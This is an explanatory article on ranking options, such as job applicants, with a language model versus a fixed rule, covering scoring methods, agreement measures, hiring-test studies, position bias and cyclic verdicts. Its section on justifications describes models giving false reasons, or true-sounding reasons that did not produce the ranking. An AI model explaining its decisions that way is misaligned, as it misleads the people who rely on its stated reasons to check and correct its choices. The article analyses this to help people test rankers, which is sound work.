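# Ranking by language model and ranking by fixed rule: ordering errors, fabricated reasons and when to trust each

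## What is the difference between ranking by a fixed rule and ranking by a language model?

Ranking means putting options in order by how well they serve some purpose. Employers rank job applicants, search engines rank documents, and housing agencies rank households when there are too few homes for everyone who needs one. The older way to automate this is a fixed rule, a written procedure that always gives the same order for the same recorded data. The newer way is to ask a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user supplies descriptions of the options and an instruction (together, the prompt), and the model returns an order, usually with a few sentences of reasons (the justification).

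The two methods differ most in how the criteria are weighted. Whoever writes a fixed rule decides in advance which facts count and how much, and anyone can check the arithmetic afterwards. A language model's weighting emerges from billions of numbers, and nobody wrote it down.

### Filters, weights and word counts

The simplest fixed rule is a hard filter, which removes every option that fails a stated condition, such as holding a licence. A filter doesn't order the remaining options, so an employer usually also needs a way to rank them. The common choice is a weighted score, which multiplies each criterion's value by a set weight and adds the results.

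For example, an employer might score four applicants for a job from 0 to 1 on experience, skills and availability. The employer wants experience to count for 50%, skills for 30% and availability for 20%.

| Applicant | Experience (weight 0.5) | Skills (weight 0.3) | Availability (weight 0.2) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
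| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

A's score, for instance, is 0.40 for experience plus 0.18 for skills plus 0.10 for availability. The order is B, A, D, C. A hard filter that requires availability of at least 0.4 would remove C before scoring and leave the other three unchanged.

The arithmetic is also the full explanation of the ranking. If D asks why A came out ahead, the employer can answer by subtracting one score from the other. A gains 0.15 on experience and loses 0.03 on skills and 0.10 on availability, so A leads by 0.02. The arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were sensible weights, and weights can be hard to defend.

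Public services use fixed rules to rank people. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses two examples. For many years, homelessness services prioritised households by their total score on the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability index that has since fallen out of favour. Emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index to sort patients into five levels of urgency, though this is less purely a fixed rule because the level depends partly on a triage nurse's judgement.

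When the options are texts, the usual fixed rule is lexical matching, which scores a text by the words it shares with a request. The best-known version is BM25, which grew out of British research on search in the 1970s and 1980s. BM25 scores each word in the request by how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is in the whole collection, then adds up the scores. A rare word such as "phlebotomy" adds far more than a common one such as "team". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. At one common setting, in a document of average length, one occurrence gives 45% of the maximum a word can contribute, two give 63% and ten give 89%. BM25 also corrects for length, because a long document is likely to contain any given word more often. In a document twice the average length, one occurrence gives about 32%. The related TF-IDF also multiplies a word's count by its rarity,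 but its basic form doesn't limit how much repetition can add. Neither takes account of word order or meaning, so a CV that mentions "nursing" many times scores nothing for the word "caregiver".

### One option, two options or the whole list

A language model can rank candidates directly from their CVs, without scores from 0 to 1, by following instructions in ordinary prose. Megagon Labs' *Rethinking Ranking* describes a recruiter who treats publications at leading conferences as a small plus, wants people with more experience in language technology ranked higher, and above all wants the most overqualified candidate placed last. A fixed rule for this would need a definition of "overqualified", but a model will return an order with or without one.

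In pointwise ranking, the model assesses one option at a time. The prompt may ask for a mark out of ten, or whether a document answers a query. *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation* (2025) describes a yes-or-no version, in which the ranking program converts the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into a score for each document and sorts the documents by score.

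A language model's ranking can come close to a fixed rule, as an experiment on hiring shows. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 10,800 synthetic freelancer profiles with 16 project briefs and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive and now old Google model, for a hiring probability on a ten-point scale. The researchers varied every attribute independently so they could measure how much each one moved the score. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and a distant match of skills by 0.7. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible statistical method that allows for interactions accounted for only 93%. In this setting, the model behaved much as if it were applying a weighted score. But the researchers needed 172,800 test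 cases to find the weights, and the weights changed when the model ranked three profiles side by side. Skills became by far the most influential attribute, experience and reputation mattered less, and the applicant's apparent gender and ethnicity mattered more.

Pairwise ranking means asking which of two options is better and repeating the question for other pairs. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of options. Four applicants make six pairs, 30 make 435, and the 698 families in one of the St. Louis datasets that Pokharel and colleagues used make 243,253. The researchers asked about 40% of the pairs to keep the number of requests manageable.

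The next step is to turn the verdicts into a list. The easiest way is Copeland's method, which *Joint Consistency* (2026) defines as scoring each option by its wins minus its losses. Suppose a model prefers B to everyone, D to A and to C, and A to C. B then scores 3, D scores 1, A scores −1 and C scores −3, which gives the list B, D, A, C. The Bradley–Terry method assigns each option a hidden strength and finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts, assuming that an option's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, change after every comparison, so the final list depends partly on the order in which the comparisons arrive. Rank Centrality, which *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes, treats the verdicts as paths between options, simulates a random walk along them, and ranks the options by how much time the walk spends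 at each. A sorting algorithm can skip many of the pairs by asking the model only for the comparisons it needs. The data-processing system LOTUS does this with quicksort, according to *ListK* (2026), though large datasets still require a great many requests.

The model's verdicts may not be consistent with any single ranking. If one verdict changed so that the model preferred C to D, then D would beat A, A would beat C and C would beat D. Copeland's method would leave all three tied at −1. Pokharel and colleagues call such a loop a circular triad. Every aggregation method has to break these loops, and the more loops there are, the more the final order depends on the method chosen.

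Listwise ranking puts all the options into one prompt and asks the model to order them all at once. *ConFit v3* (2026) applies it to recruitment. A program that needs less computation first picks 20 CVs for a job post, and the language model then reorders them. The CVs average about 1,240 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so the model needs about 25,000 tokens of input for each ranking. For longer lists, some systems use a sliding window and order a subset of the documents at each step.

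A generated list has no score for each option, so an employer cannot apply a pass mark to it. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) study a hybrid in which several candidates share a prompt but each still gets its own score. Any shared prompt can lead to order dependence, where merely listing the same options in a different order changes the ranking. Pointwise prompts avoid this because each contains only one option.

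No single method is best for every task. For matching documents to queries, *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) reports that pairwise and listwise methods do much better than traditional pointwise ones. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that pointwise prompts tended to do better than pairwise ones at placing texts on a scale, and at lower cost. Its pointwise scores were averages of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This separates texts that would otherwise get the same whole number, and may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers.

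### Measuring how far two orders agree

Suppose the weights in the table reflect what the employer wants, so the right order for this job is B, A, D, C. The employer gives the four files to a model, which returns B, D, A, C, with the justification that D ranks above A because D has more experience.

Four applicants make six pairs, and the two orders agree on five of them. The sixth, A and D, is an ordering error, meaning a pair in the reverse of its known right order. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical orders score 1, reversed orders score −1, and a score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

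Spearman's rho is the correlation between the positions that options hold in the two rankings, and it again ranges from 1 to −1. It uses squared differences in position, so one applicant who falls ten places lowers it more than ten who each fall one. Here A and D have each moved one place, which gives a rho of 0.8.

Search researchers mostly use nDCG@10, which rewards relevant items near the top of the first ten places. Each item adds a gain based on its relevance, and the gain shrinks further down the list. The total is then divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect list scores 1, though many papers multiply by 100. With the employer's weighted scores as the relevance values, the model's list scores 0.9985.

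So how serious the mistake looks depends on the measure. If the employer has two interviews to offer, A loses the second one to D, even though nDCG@10 is nearly perfect. Frohmann and colleagues similarly point out that two systems that match on ranking quality can let different candidates through a pass mark, because nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the top ten, while a pass mark depends on the scores themselves.

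None of these measures covers the justification, which is false here because A has 0.8 for experience and D has 0.5. The justification is a fabricated claim, meaning a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support.

### Reasons before the order, or after it

A language model generates text in sequence, and each token depends on those before it, so a justification can affect a ranking only if it comes first. In the hiring experiment, the prompt asked for the score first and then for a justification of at most two sentences. Hoffmann and colleagues requested the justification partly because earlier work had shown that explaining improves performance on complex tasks, but the models in that work reasoned before they answered. In the hiring experiment, the instruction to justify may have influenced the score, since it was in the prompt, but the justification itself could not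 have, because the model wrote it after the score. One test format in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) explicitly tells the model to generate its verdict before the explanation.

Other systems put the reasoning first. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) describes rankers that summarise and compare the documents at length before ordering them, and finds that longer reasoning does not substantially improve the result. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a stricter design. The model first writes short notes on each option, with passages from the source as evidence. Once the notes can no longer be edited, the model scores each criterion from them alone. A fixed rule, a weighted sum of the scores, then produces the ranking.

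Writing the reasons first can make a ranking worse. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to give the same relevance label twice, once before a written rationale and once after it, and ranked documents by the model's probabilities at each point. On a standard set of search questions from 2019, nDCG@10 was 72.7 for the label before the rationale and 68.2 for the label after it. They suggest that ranking depends on small differences between documents that would all be labelled "True", and that writing a rationale first reduces those differences.

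That result covers only pointwise scoring. In contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judging answers became less consistent on both test sets when they gave a verdict without explaining it first. Both results could hold, since explaining first might make a judge's verdicts more consistent while losing the fine gradations needed to rank a long list.

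### Three questions about one answer

The model's answer about the four applicants raises three separate questions: whether the order is right, whether the stated reasons are true, and whether those reasons decided the order. A justification is accurate if all its factual claims agree with the supplied text. It is faithful if it names the factors that moved the ranking and no others. The answer to any one of the three questions can be no even when the answers to the other two are yes.

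A model can produce a wrong order and justify it with reasons that are true and that determined the order. Suppose it in effect weights experience at 0.4, skills at 0.3 and availability at 0.3. The scores are then 0.78 for B, 0.71 for D, 0.65 for A and 0.54 for C, which matches its order of B, D, A, C. The model's stated reason is that D's better availability and slightly better skills outweigh A's longer experience. This is true under those weights, but the order is wrong because the employer wanted experience to count for more.

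Now suppose the model ranks on skills alone and misreads A's 0.6 as 0.8. It returns B, A, D, C, which is right by luck, and explains that A has stronger skills than D. The model did rank A above D for that reason, but A's skills are not actually stronger than D's.

The remaining failure is the hardest to notice. The model returns B, A, D, C and states that A ranks above D because A has more experience. The order is right and A does have more experience, but the model put A ahead of D because A's file came earlier in the prompt. If A's experience were only 0.5, A's weighted score would fall to 0.53 and the rule would put A last, while this model would still list A second. Readers can't detect this from the answer, because a model that had weighed experience properly could have written the same sentence.

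The original answer, which put D above A for "more experience", has the wrong order and gives a false reason. The third question, whether that reason produced the ranking, is still unanswered. The model may have misread a file and ranked D higher for experience, or it may have ranked D higher for availability and given experience as a plausible reason. To find out, someone would have to change the experience values in the files, run the ranking again and see whether D moves.

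## How often does a language model misorder options whose right order is known?

To count ordering errors, researchers need to know the right order. In real hiring they rarely do, because recruiters disagree with one another and employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Researchers therefore write two test résumés for the same job, giving one every relevant qualification in the other plus at least one more. The résumé with more qualifications should rank first, whatever weight an employer puts on each qualification.

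### Résumés with a built-in order

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, state the idea as two axioms. They divide everything in a résumé into attributes relevant to the job and attributes that should make no difference, such as the applicant's name or an unrelated hobby. If R(c) is the set of relevant attributes that candidate c has, the axioms are:

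- Strict preference: if R(c) contains everything in R(c′) and something more, c should rank above c′.
- Indifference: if R(c) and R(c′) are the same, neither candidate should rank above the other.

To make the test pairs, the researchers collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a base résumé that met the requirements exactly. Removing one to three required qualifications made a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred ones made a stronger candidate. Rewording the base résumé and adding a name or an award that hinted at race and gender made an equally qualified one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of variants, in case models favour their own writing.

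Each model under test saw two résumés in random order and could either choose one or abstain. Criterion validity is the fraction of unequal pairs in which it chose the better candidate. With S for the set of unequal pairs, c⁺ for the better candidate, c⁻ for the weaker one and P(c⁺, c⁻) for the model's choice, the formula is:

criterion validity = (number of pairs in S where P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺) / (number of pairs in S)

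Random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers split the failures into unjustified selections, where the model chose the weaker candidate, and unjustified abstentions, where it declined to choose. Only the first kind is an ordering error, because an abstention doesn't rank the candidates.

The table averages the results over the two sets of résumés.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Wrong selections as a share of failures |
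|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.865 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.785 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.93 | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.545 | 0.82 | 0.915 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.755 | 0.77 | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.715 | 0.82 | 6% |

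Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 0.96. All nine models came out between July 2024 and August 2025. The names of the Gemma and Llama models include their sizes in billions of parameters, but the makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish the sizes of their models.

Most models improved sharply as the gap between candidates widened. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in barely half of pairs that differed by one qualification and in over 90% of those that differed by three. Castleman and colleagues suspect that narrow gaps are common in competitive hiring, in which case the first column matters most.

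The models reversed pairs much less often than the table might suggest. Multiplying each model's overall failure rate by the share of those failures that were wrong selections gives reversals in about 18% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, but about 2% or fewer for each of the other eight. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest average in the table because it abstained so often, yet it reversed far fewer pairs than the smaller Llama model. But an employer who needs a complete ranking can't accept abstentions. If the models had to choose on those pairs and did no better than chance, Claude Sonnet 4 would misorder about 5% of the pairs that differ by one qualification, and GPT-4o-mini about 24%.

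For equally qualified candidates the right answer is to abstain, and the models varied far more on these pairs. On software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 99% of equal pairs, GPT-5 on 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 95%, but Gemma 3 12B abstained on 37% and Llama 3.1 8B on 18%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96%, but a model that abstains readily will do well on equal pairs and badly on unequal ones, so the two scores need to be read together. GPT-5 was less reliable outside software, abstaining on 84% of equal pairs for nurse practitioner jobs and on 66% of the pairs that compared a man with an equally qualified woman for a job as a wind turbine technician.

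The results also depended on the résumés and the wording of the prompt. The researchers took résumés that real applicants had posted on Reddit and edited them to create the same gaps. With these, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average, and GPT-5's fell from 0.94 to 0.87 on software engineering jobs. Rewording the prompt by hand lowered the average by only 0.06, but Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

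Small models do worse when they score each résumé alone. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 102 synthetic candidates, covering 17 occupations and three levels of competence. In the main results, the stronger candidate got the higher score in 55% to 78% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so some of the remaining pairs were tied rather than reversed. Llama 3.1 8B scored the highest, 78%, when the prompt used the chat format from its training, but only 62% when the prompt was plain text.

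### Scores, verdicts and checklists for the same résumés

A model's error rate also depends on the form of answer the prompt asks for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* with newer models, again using test items written so that their right order was known. For each of 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they used GPT-5.6 to write a baseline résumé that met every requirement. Seven variants lacked one, two or all three of a chosen set of required qualifications, and seven more added preferred ones, making 15 résumés per job and 210 in all.

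Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judged them: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, the last of which has about 120 billion parameters. Each model judged each résumé 20 times, because answers can vary from call to call. The researchers compared six forms of answer, which they call decision interfaces:

- a verdict of shortlist or reject
- a mark from 1 to 5
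- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist that labels each qualification present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of four

The next table shows for how many of 14 jobs the model's average judgement fell after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé. The last column is the score cutoff that best reproduces the model's verdicts.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | 1–5 mark | 0–100 score | Best cutoff |
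|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 73 |

The 0–100 scores almost always moved in the right direction. Even when the résumé was missing only one requirement, every model's average score fell for at least 11 of the 14 jobs. That count includes even slight falls, so it doesn't show whether the scores fell far enough. The verdicts were much less responsive, and Nemotron-3-Ultra's didn't change for any job when one or two requirements were missing. Adding preferred qualifications changed the verdicts even less, but that isn't an error, because the baseline résumé already met every requirement and deserved to pass.

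A model can lower a résumé's score for missing required skills and still shortlist it, as MiniMax-M3 did for a backend engineer job. The job requires backend experience, REST APIs, SQL and automated testing. The baseline résumé received an average score of 72.0. Removing three of the required skills lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred skills to the baseline raised it to 81.2. The model shortlisted every version every time.

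The cutoffs explain part of this, since 59.5 is above MiniMax-M3's cutoff of 53. DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B would reject a résumé with the same score, so an employer who switches models can't keep the old pass mark. A cutoff also doesn't always reproduce a model's verdicts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the agreement on shortlisted and rejected résumés, was 99% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

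A checklist should be easier, since the model only has to check whether the résumé contains each item. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for removed requirements ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a problem for any system in which a model extracts the facts and a hard filter acts on them, because if the model marks a missing licence as present, the filter will let the applicant through.

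In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the score also changed by different amounts depending on which required qualification was missing. An employer might well agree with this unequal weighting, so it isn't necessarily an error.

When the models compared résumés side by side, the order of the résumés affected their choices. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Some of these failures may have been ties, which the prompt allowed. With four résumés in the prompt, the models were still most likely to pick the strongest, but they picked it most often when it came last and less often the nearer it was to the top.

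Roy and colleagues also had fifteen experts in the jobs check the built-in order by comparing baseline résumés with edited ones. About 80% of their 186 judgements matched the intended order. In the rest, the experts favoured the wrong résumé or saw no difference, even though the form highlighted the edits. Some of these mismatches were probably due to carelessness, but a few of the edits may also have been less relevant to the job than the researchers assumed. When experts disagree with the intended order this often, a model's error rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret.

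The newest closed model that either hiring study tested is GPT-5, from August 2025. Roy and colleagues used the later GPT-5.6 to write résumés but not to judge them. Newer and larger models generally did better in Castleman and colleagues' results, so the leading closed models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes on pairs like these. But the results for the four open-weight models are a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

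### Compressed scores and ties

Language models scoring on a scale from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible scores. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, asked three open-weight models to score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* describes the same clustering on round numbers and notes that these numbers are much more common in ordinary text. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

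Gondara and colleagues measured how many effective levels a scale has by dividing 1 by the probability that two random answers get the same score. One model gave two answers the same score 14.3% of the time, as it would if it used seven levels equally often. Across the three models and two versions of the calculation, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 12 effective levels. A 1–5 scale had three or four, so a scale with twenty times as many values gave only two or three times the resolution.

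Ties matter most at the top of a list. With about four answers per prompt, two or more tied for the top score on 40% to 47% of prompts when scored from 0 to 100, and on 77% or 78% when simply accepted or rejected. A program that must pick one winner then has to choose among the tied answers at random, which is as bad for the answers passed over as an ordering error.

Some versions of Kendall's tau hide the effect of ties. Suppose the right order is a, b, c, and a model accepts a and b but rejects c. Dividing by all the pairs, as the earlier definition does, gives a tau of 0.67. A common variant, tau-b, divides by a smaller number when there are ties and gives 0.82. Yet a program using these verdicts to choose between a and b would be right only half the time. By tau-b, accept or reject was the best format for two of the three models. Gondara and colleagues used GPT-4's scores as the reference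 order, so all the study's figures measure agreement with another model, not with people.

Gondara and colleagues expect that the probability-weighted averages described earlier would remove most of the ties, but they recorded only the model's most likely answer.

Scores can also bunch in one part of the scale. In *You're Hired* (2026), a study of how to choose models to work together, a language model acted as interviewer and gave all ten candidates 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed. The researchers then showed it up to ten transcripts side by side and told it not to give identical scores unless the answers were indistinguishable. This should separate the candidates, but it also encourages the model to find differences between equals, the mistake that the equally qualified résumés were meant to detect.

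*Before the Action* (2026) reports that 95% to 98% of marks in scientific subjects were 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Comparing the same systems head to head spread them out more and changed their order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the subject. No right order was known, so the disagreement shows that at least one of the rankings contains errors, but not which one.

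Where true scores are known, models' scores tend to fall closer to the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) compared scores from GPT-5 and two other models with known scores on a clinical scale from 0 to 5. On average, the models scored too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. That alone wouldn't change a ranking, but it narrows the gaps between options, so random variation can reverse their order more easily. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025) likewise found that Google's Gemini Pro distinguished poorly between the 246 academic articles it graded. All the articles came from leading journals, however, so their quality may not have varied much.

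### Criteria that conflict

The main limit of the hiring results is that nested qualifications are the easy case. In most real choices, each option is better in some respect, and the right order depends on the weights. None of the six pairs among the four applicants in the earlier example is nested. Even B, who beats D on experience and skills, has lower availability. The strict-preference axiom doesn't apply to any of those pairs, so a model could pass every test in Castleman and colleagues' study and still give experience half the weight the employer wants. They describe good results on their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

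An older benchmark comes closer to a real trade-off, because its conditions can conflict and the prompt states which one has priority. In *Multi-Conditional Ranking with Large Language Models*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) give the example of someone choosing a film. The films should be ordered from shortest to longest (low priority) and by rating (medium priority), but the highest-rated one should go last because the person has already seen it (high priority). The test lists had three, five or seven items and one, two or three conditions. Each combination had about 1,000 examples with short items and about 1,000 with paragraphs.

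The models, which included GPT-4, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, all did reasonably well with three items and one condition. With seven items and three conditions, the proportion of lists in exactly the right order fell almost to zero. This is a strict measure, since seven items can go in 5,040 orders and a single swap counts as complete failure. On average, a substantial number of items were still in the correct position. However, a short program given the underlying labels, such as each film's length and rating, would sort every list perfectly.

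Conditions about position, such as an instruction to move whichever item would come last to the front, caused the most trouble. A model writes its list from the beginning, so it has to work out the whole order before it can name the first item. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka raised accuracy by up to 14.4% by having the model extract the conditions, sort them by priority, and then apply them to the list one at a time. Part of the remaining error comes from the first two steps, before any ranking takes place. With three conditions and paragraph-length items, GPT-4 extracted and sorted the conditions correctly 86% of the time, and the much smaller Mistral 7B 67% of the time. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

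### Longer lists and missing items

A low error rate on pairs can still produce an unreliable list. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, works this out for Copeland's method when the model sees every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose each verdict has the same independent chance ε of being wrong. The best of N options gets its full score only if the model decides correctly in its favour in both comparisons with each of the other N − 1 options:

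probability of the correct top score = (1 − ε)^(2(N − 1))

With an error rate of 5%, the probability for the top option is 74% with four options, 40% with ten and 5% with thirty. Li shows that the probability also falls with list length for options lower down.

These figures overstate the problem. One wrong verdict takes one point from the best option, which should lead the runner-up by two, so it can miss its full score and still finish first. The share of wrong verdicts also stays at 5% however long the list is, though among thirty applicants that means about 22 of the 435 pairs on each pass. The figures assume that every pair is equally likely to be misjudged, but Castleman and colleagues found far more failures between candidates who were nearly level. In practice, many of the mistakes would be swaps between close neighbours, which matter most when the neighbours are on either side of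 the interview cutoff.

A model that writes out the whole list at once can leave items out. Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, asked seven models to sort 1,440 lists of numbers or words, with between 2 and 256 items each. One score measured how well the model ordered the items it returned, and another measured whether they were the same items it had received, with deductions for missing and invented ones. On the basic tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 for order but 0.912 for keeping the items, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.989 and 0.709.

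Difficulty with sorting doesn't explain the losses. On a set of tasks where the lists were already in order or contained every item twice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.000 for order but only 0.913 for keeping the items. The best model overall, o3-mini, had a different problem. When told to sort number words such as "three" and "one" alphabetically, it often converted them to figures and sorted those, returning an ordered list of items that weren't in the input. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and sorting words is much simpler than judging CVs, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would handle job applications.

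*RLPO* (2026) found the same weakness with long texts. The researchers trained a model to write out a ranking of reviews, and its performance fell sharply when they lengthened the list from 10 reviews to 20 and 30. At 50, it often left reviews out. Scoring the reviews one at a time avoided this.

*RankLLM* (2025) describes a software package for ranking with language models. Faulty lists are common enough that the package includes a tool to count three types: lists in the wrong format, lists that repeat a document and lists that leave one out. Whoever writes the ranking program decides how to handle them. In *Likert or Not* (2025), the program retried a failed request up to three times. If a document in the batch still had no valid rank, the program put it last and gave it a relevance score of zero.

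That may be a sensible default for a search experiment. In hiring, it would put an applicant at the bottom of the batch because the model had left them out of its answer, and the final list would look the same as if the model had judged them the worst. Unlike an ordering error, an omission is easy to detect without knowing the right order, because the program only has to check that every name it sent to the model came back exactly once.

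## Does the ranking change when nothing relevant has changed?

Order dependence, like a missing name, can be detected without knowing the correct ranking. The test is to shuffle the applicants' files, run the model again and compare the two rankings. If they differ, at most one is right. A weighted score passes automatically because each applicant's total depends only on that applicant's file. Language models often fail the test when a prompt contains several options.

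### How position gets into a score

A language model processes a prompt from beginning to end, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the prompt lists the applicants as A, B, C, D, the model processes A's file with no information about the others and D's file with information about all three. Reversing the list reverses these conditions. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, write an option's score as:

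score of option i = f(context, option i, options before i, position of i)

The context is the instruction plus whatever the options are judged against, such as a job description. Reordering the files changes the last two inputs but nothing about the applicants. Position has its own effect because the model encodes the distance between tokens, and moving a file down the list puts it further from the context.

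Training can add to the bias. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, point out that the relevant passages in a widely used set of training examples cluster near the top of the input. A model trained on these examples can learn to favour the top places. Ranking programs sometimes make the bias worse. When a model leaves passages out of its answer, the program commonly appends them in their original order, so the output keeps part of the input order.

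The favoured position varies between models and tasks. Qiao and colleagues found that three existing rankers did worse when the relevant passage came late in the prompt, while the models in Roy and colleagues' hiring test favoured résumés that came later. So an employer can't fix the problem by deducting a standard amount from whoever is listed first.

Favouring items by position may also be the smaller part of the problem. Frohmann and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, grade 100 search results per query in batches of 20, then repeated this with the results in different orders. A document's place in its batch and the batch it fell into explained less than a fifth of the variation in its score. The rest is consistent with an effect of the other documents in the batch, though it may include other interactions. In a related test, they replaced one of the 100 documents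 and compared the order of the other 99. The top ten among those 99 changed for 75% of queries. With a weighted score, C's withdrawal could never change the order of A and D.

### Verdicts that form a cycle

The loops (cycles) described earlier can arise even when every pairwise verdict has a true reason. Suppose a model picks A over D because A has more experience (0.8 against 0.5), D over C because D has better availability (1.0 against 0.2), and C over A because C has more experience (0.9 against 0.8). A weighted score can't produce intransitive preferences like these, because it compares a single total for each applicant.

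A cycle can make the final list depend on the starting order even if the model's verdict on each pair never changes. Suppose applicant A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. Bubble sort compares neighbours in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It makes no swaps if the list starts as A, D, C, as D, C, A or as C, A, D, so these three starting orders give three different final lists, each with a different applicant on top.

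In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) distinguished these cycles from verdicts that flip when the two options swap places. They described their study as the first to identify cycles in ranking by language models. For each of 43 search queries, they asked nine models, including GPT-4, to compare every pair of 100 passages in both orders. They recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

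GPT-4 produced only about 79 strict cycles per query among the 161,700 groups of three in a hundred passages. About 4,450 more groups were inconsistent because of ties, for instance when the first passage tied with the second and the second with the third, but the third beat the first. So most of the inconsistency came from pairs whose verdict depended on their order in the prompt. A low number of strict cycles doesn't necessarily mean that a model ranks consistently. Gemma 7B had fewer than one per query, but it favoured the first passage in the prompt so strongly that it rarely gave the firm verdicts a cycle needs.

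The researchers then started a bubble sort from an unfavourable order, the reverse of the model's own ranking from all the pairs. GPT-4's nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, was 72.0 from the usual BM25 order and 39.6 from this one. A relevant passage near the bottom has to move past many others, and one tie or mistaken verdict can stop it. Heapsort, which makes its comparisons in a different pattern, lost less than a point. The journal version of *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) used a milder test that reversed the BM25 order. GPT-4's score fell only to 67.7, but Llama 3 8B's fell from 65.4 to 41.5. These models are old, and current ones may give contradictory verdicts less often, but any remaining cycle can affect a sorting algorithm in the same way.

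### An index of order dependence

Frohmann and colleagues measure order dependence by running a model on the same options in several random orders, usually ten. They compute Kendall's tau for every pair of resulting rankings and take the mean:

order-dependence index = (1 − mean tau) / 2

The index is 0 if every input order gives the same ranking and 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated.

Suppose an employer shuffles the four files three times, and the model returns B, A, D, C twice and B, D, A, C once. The two identical lists have a tau of 1. Each has a tau of 0.67 with the third list, which orders one of the six pairs differently. The mean tau is 0.78 and the index is 0.11.

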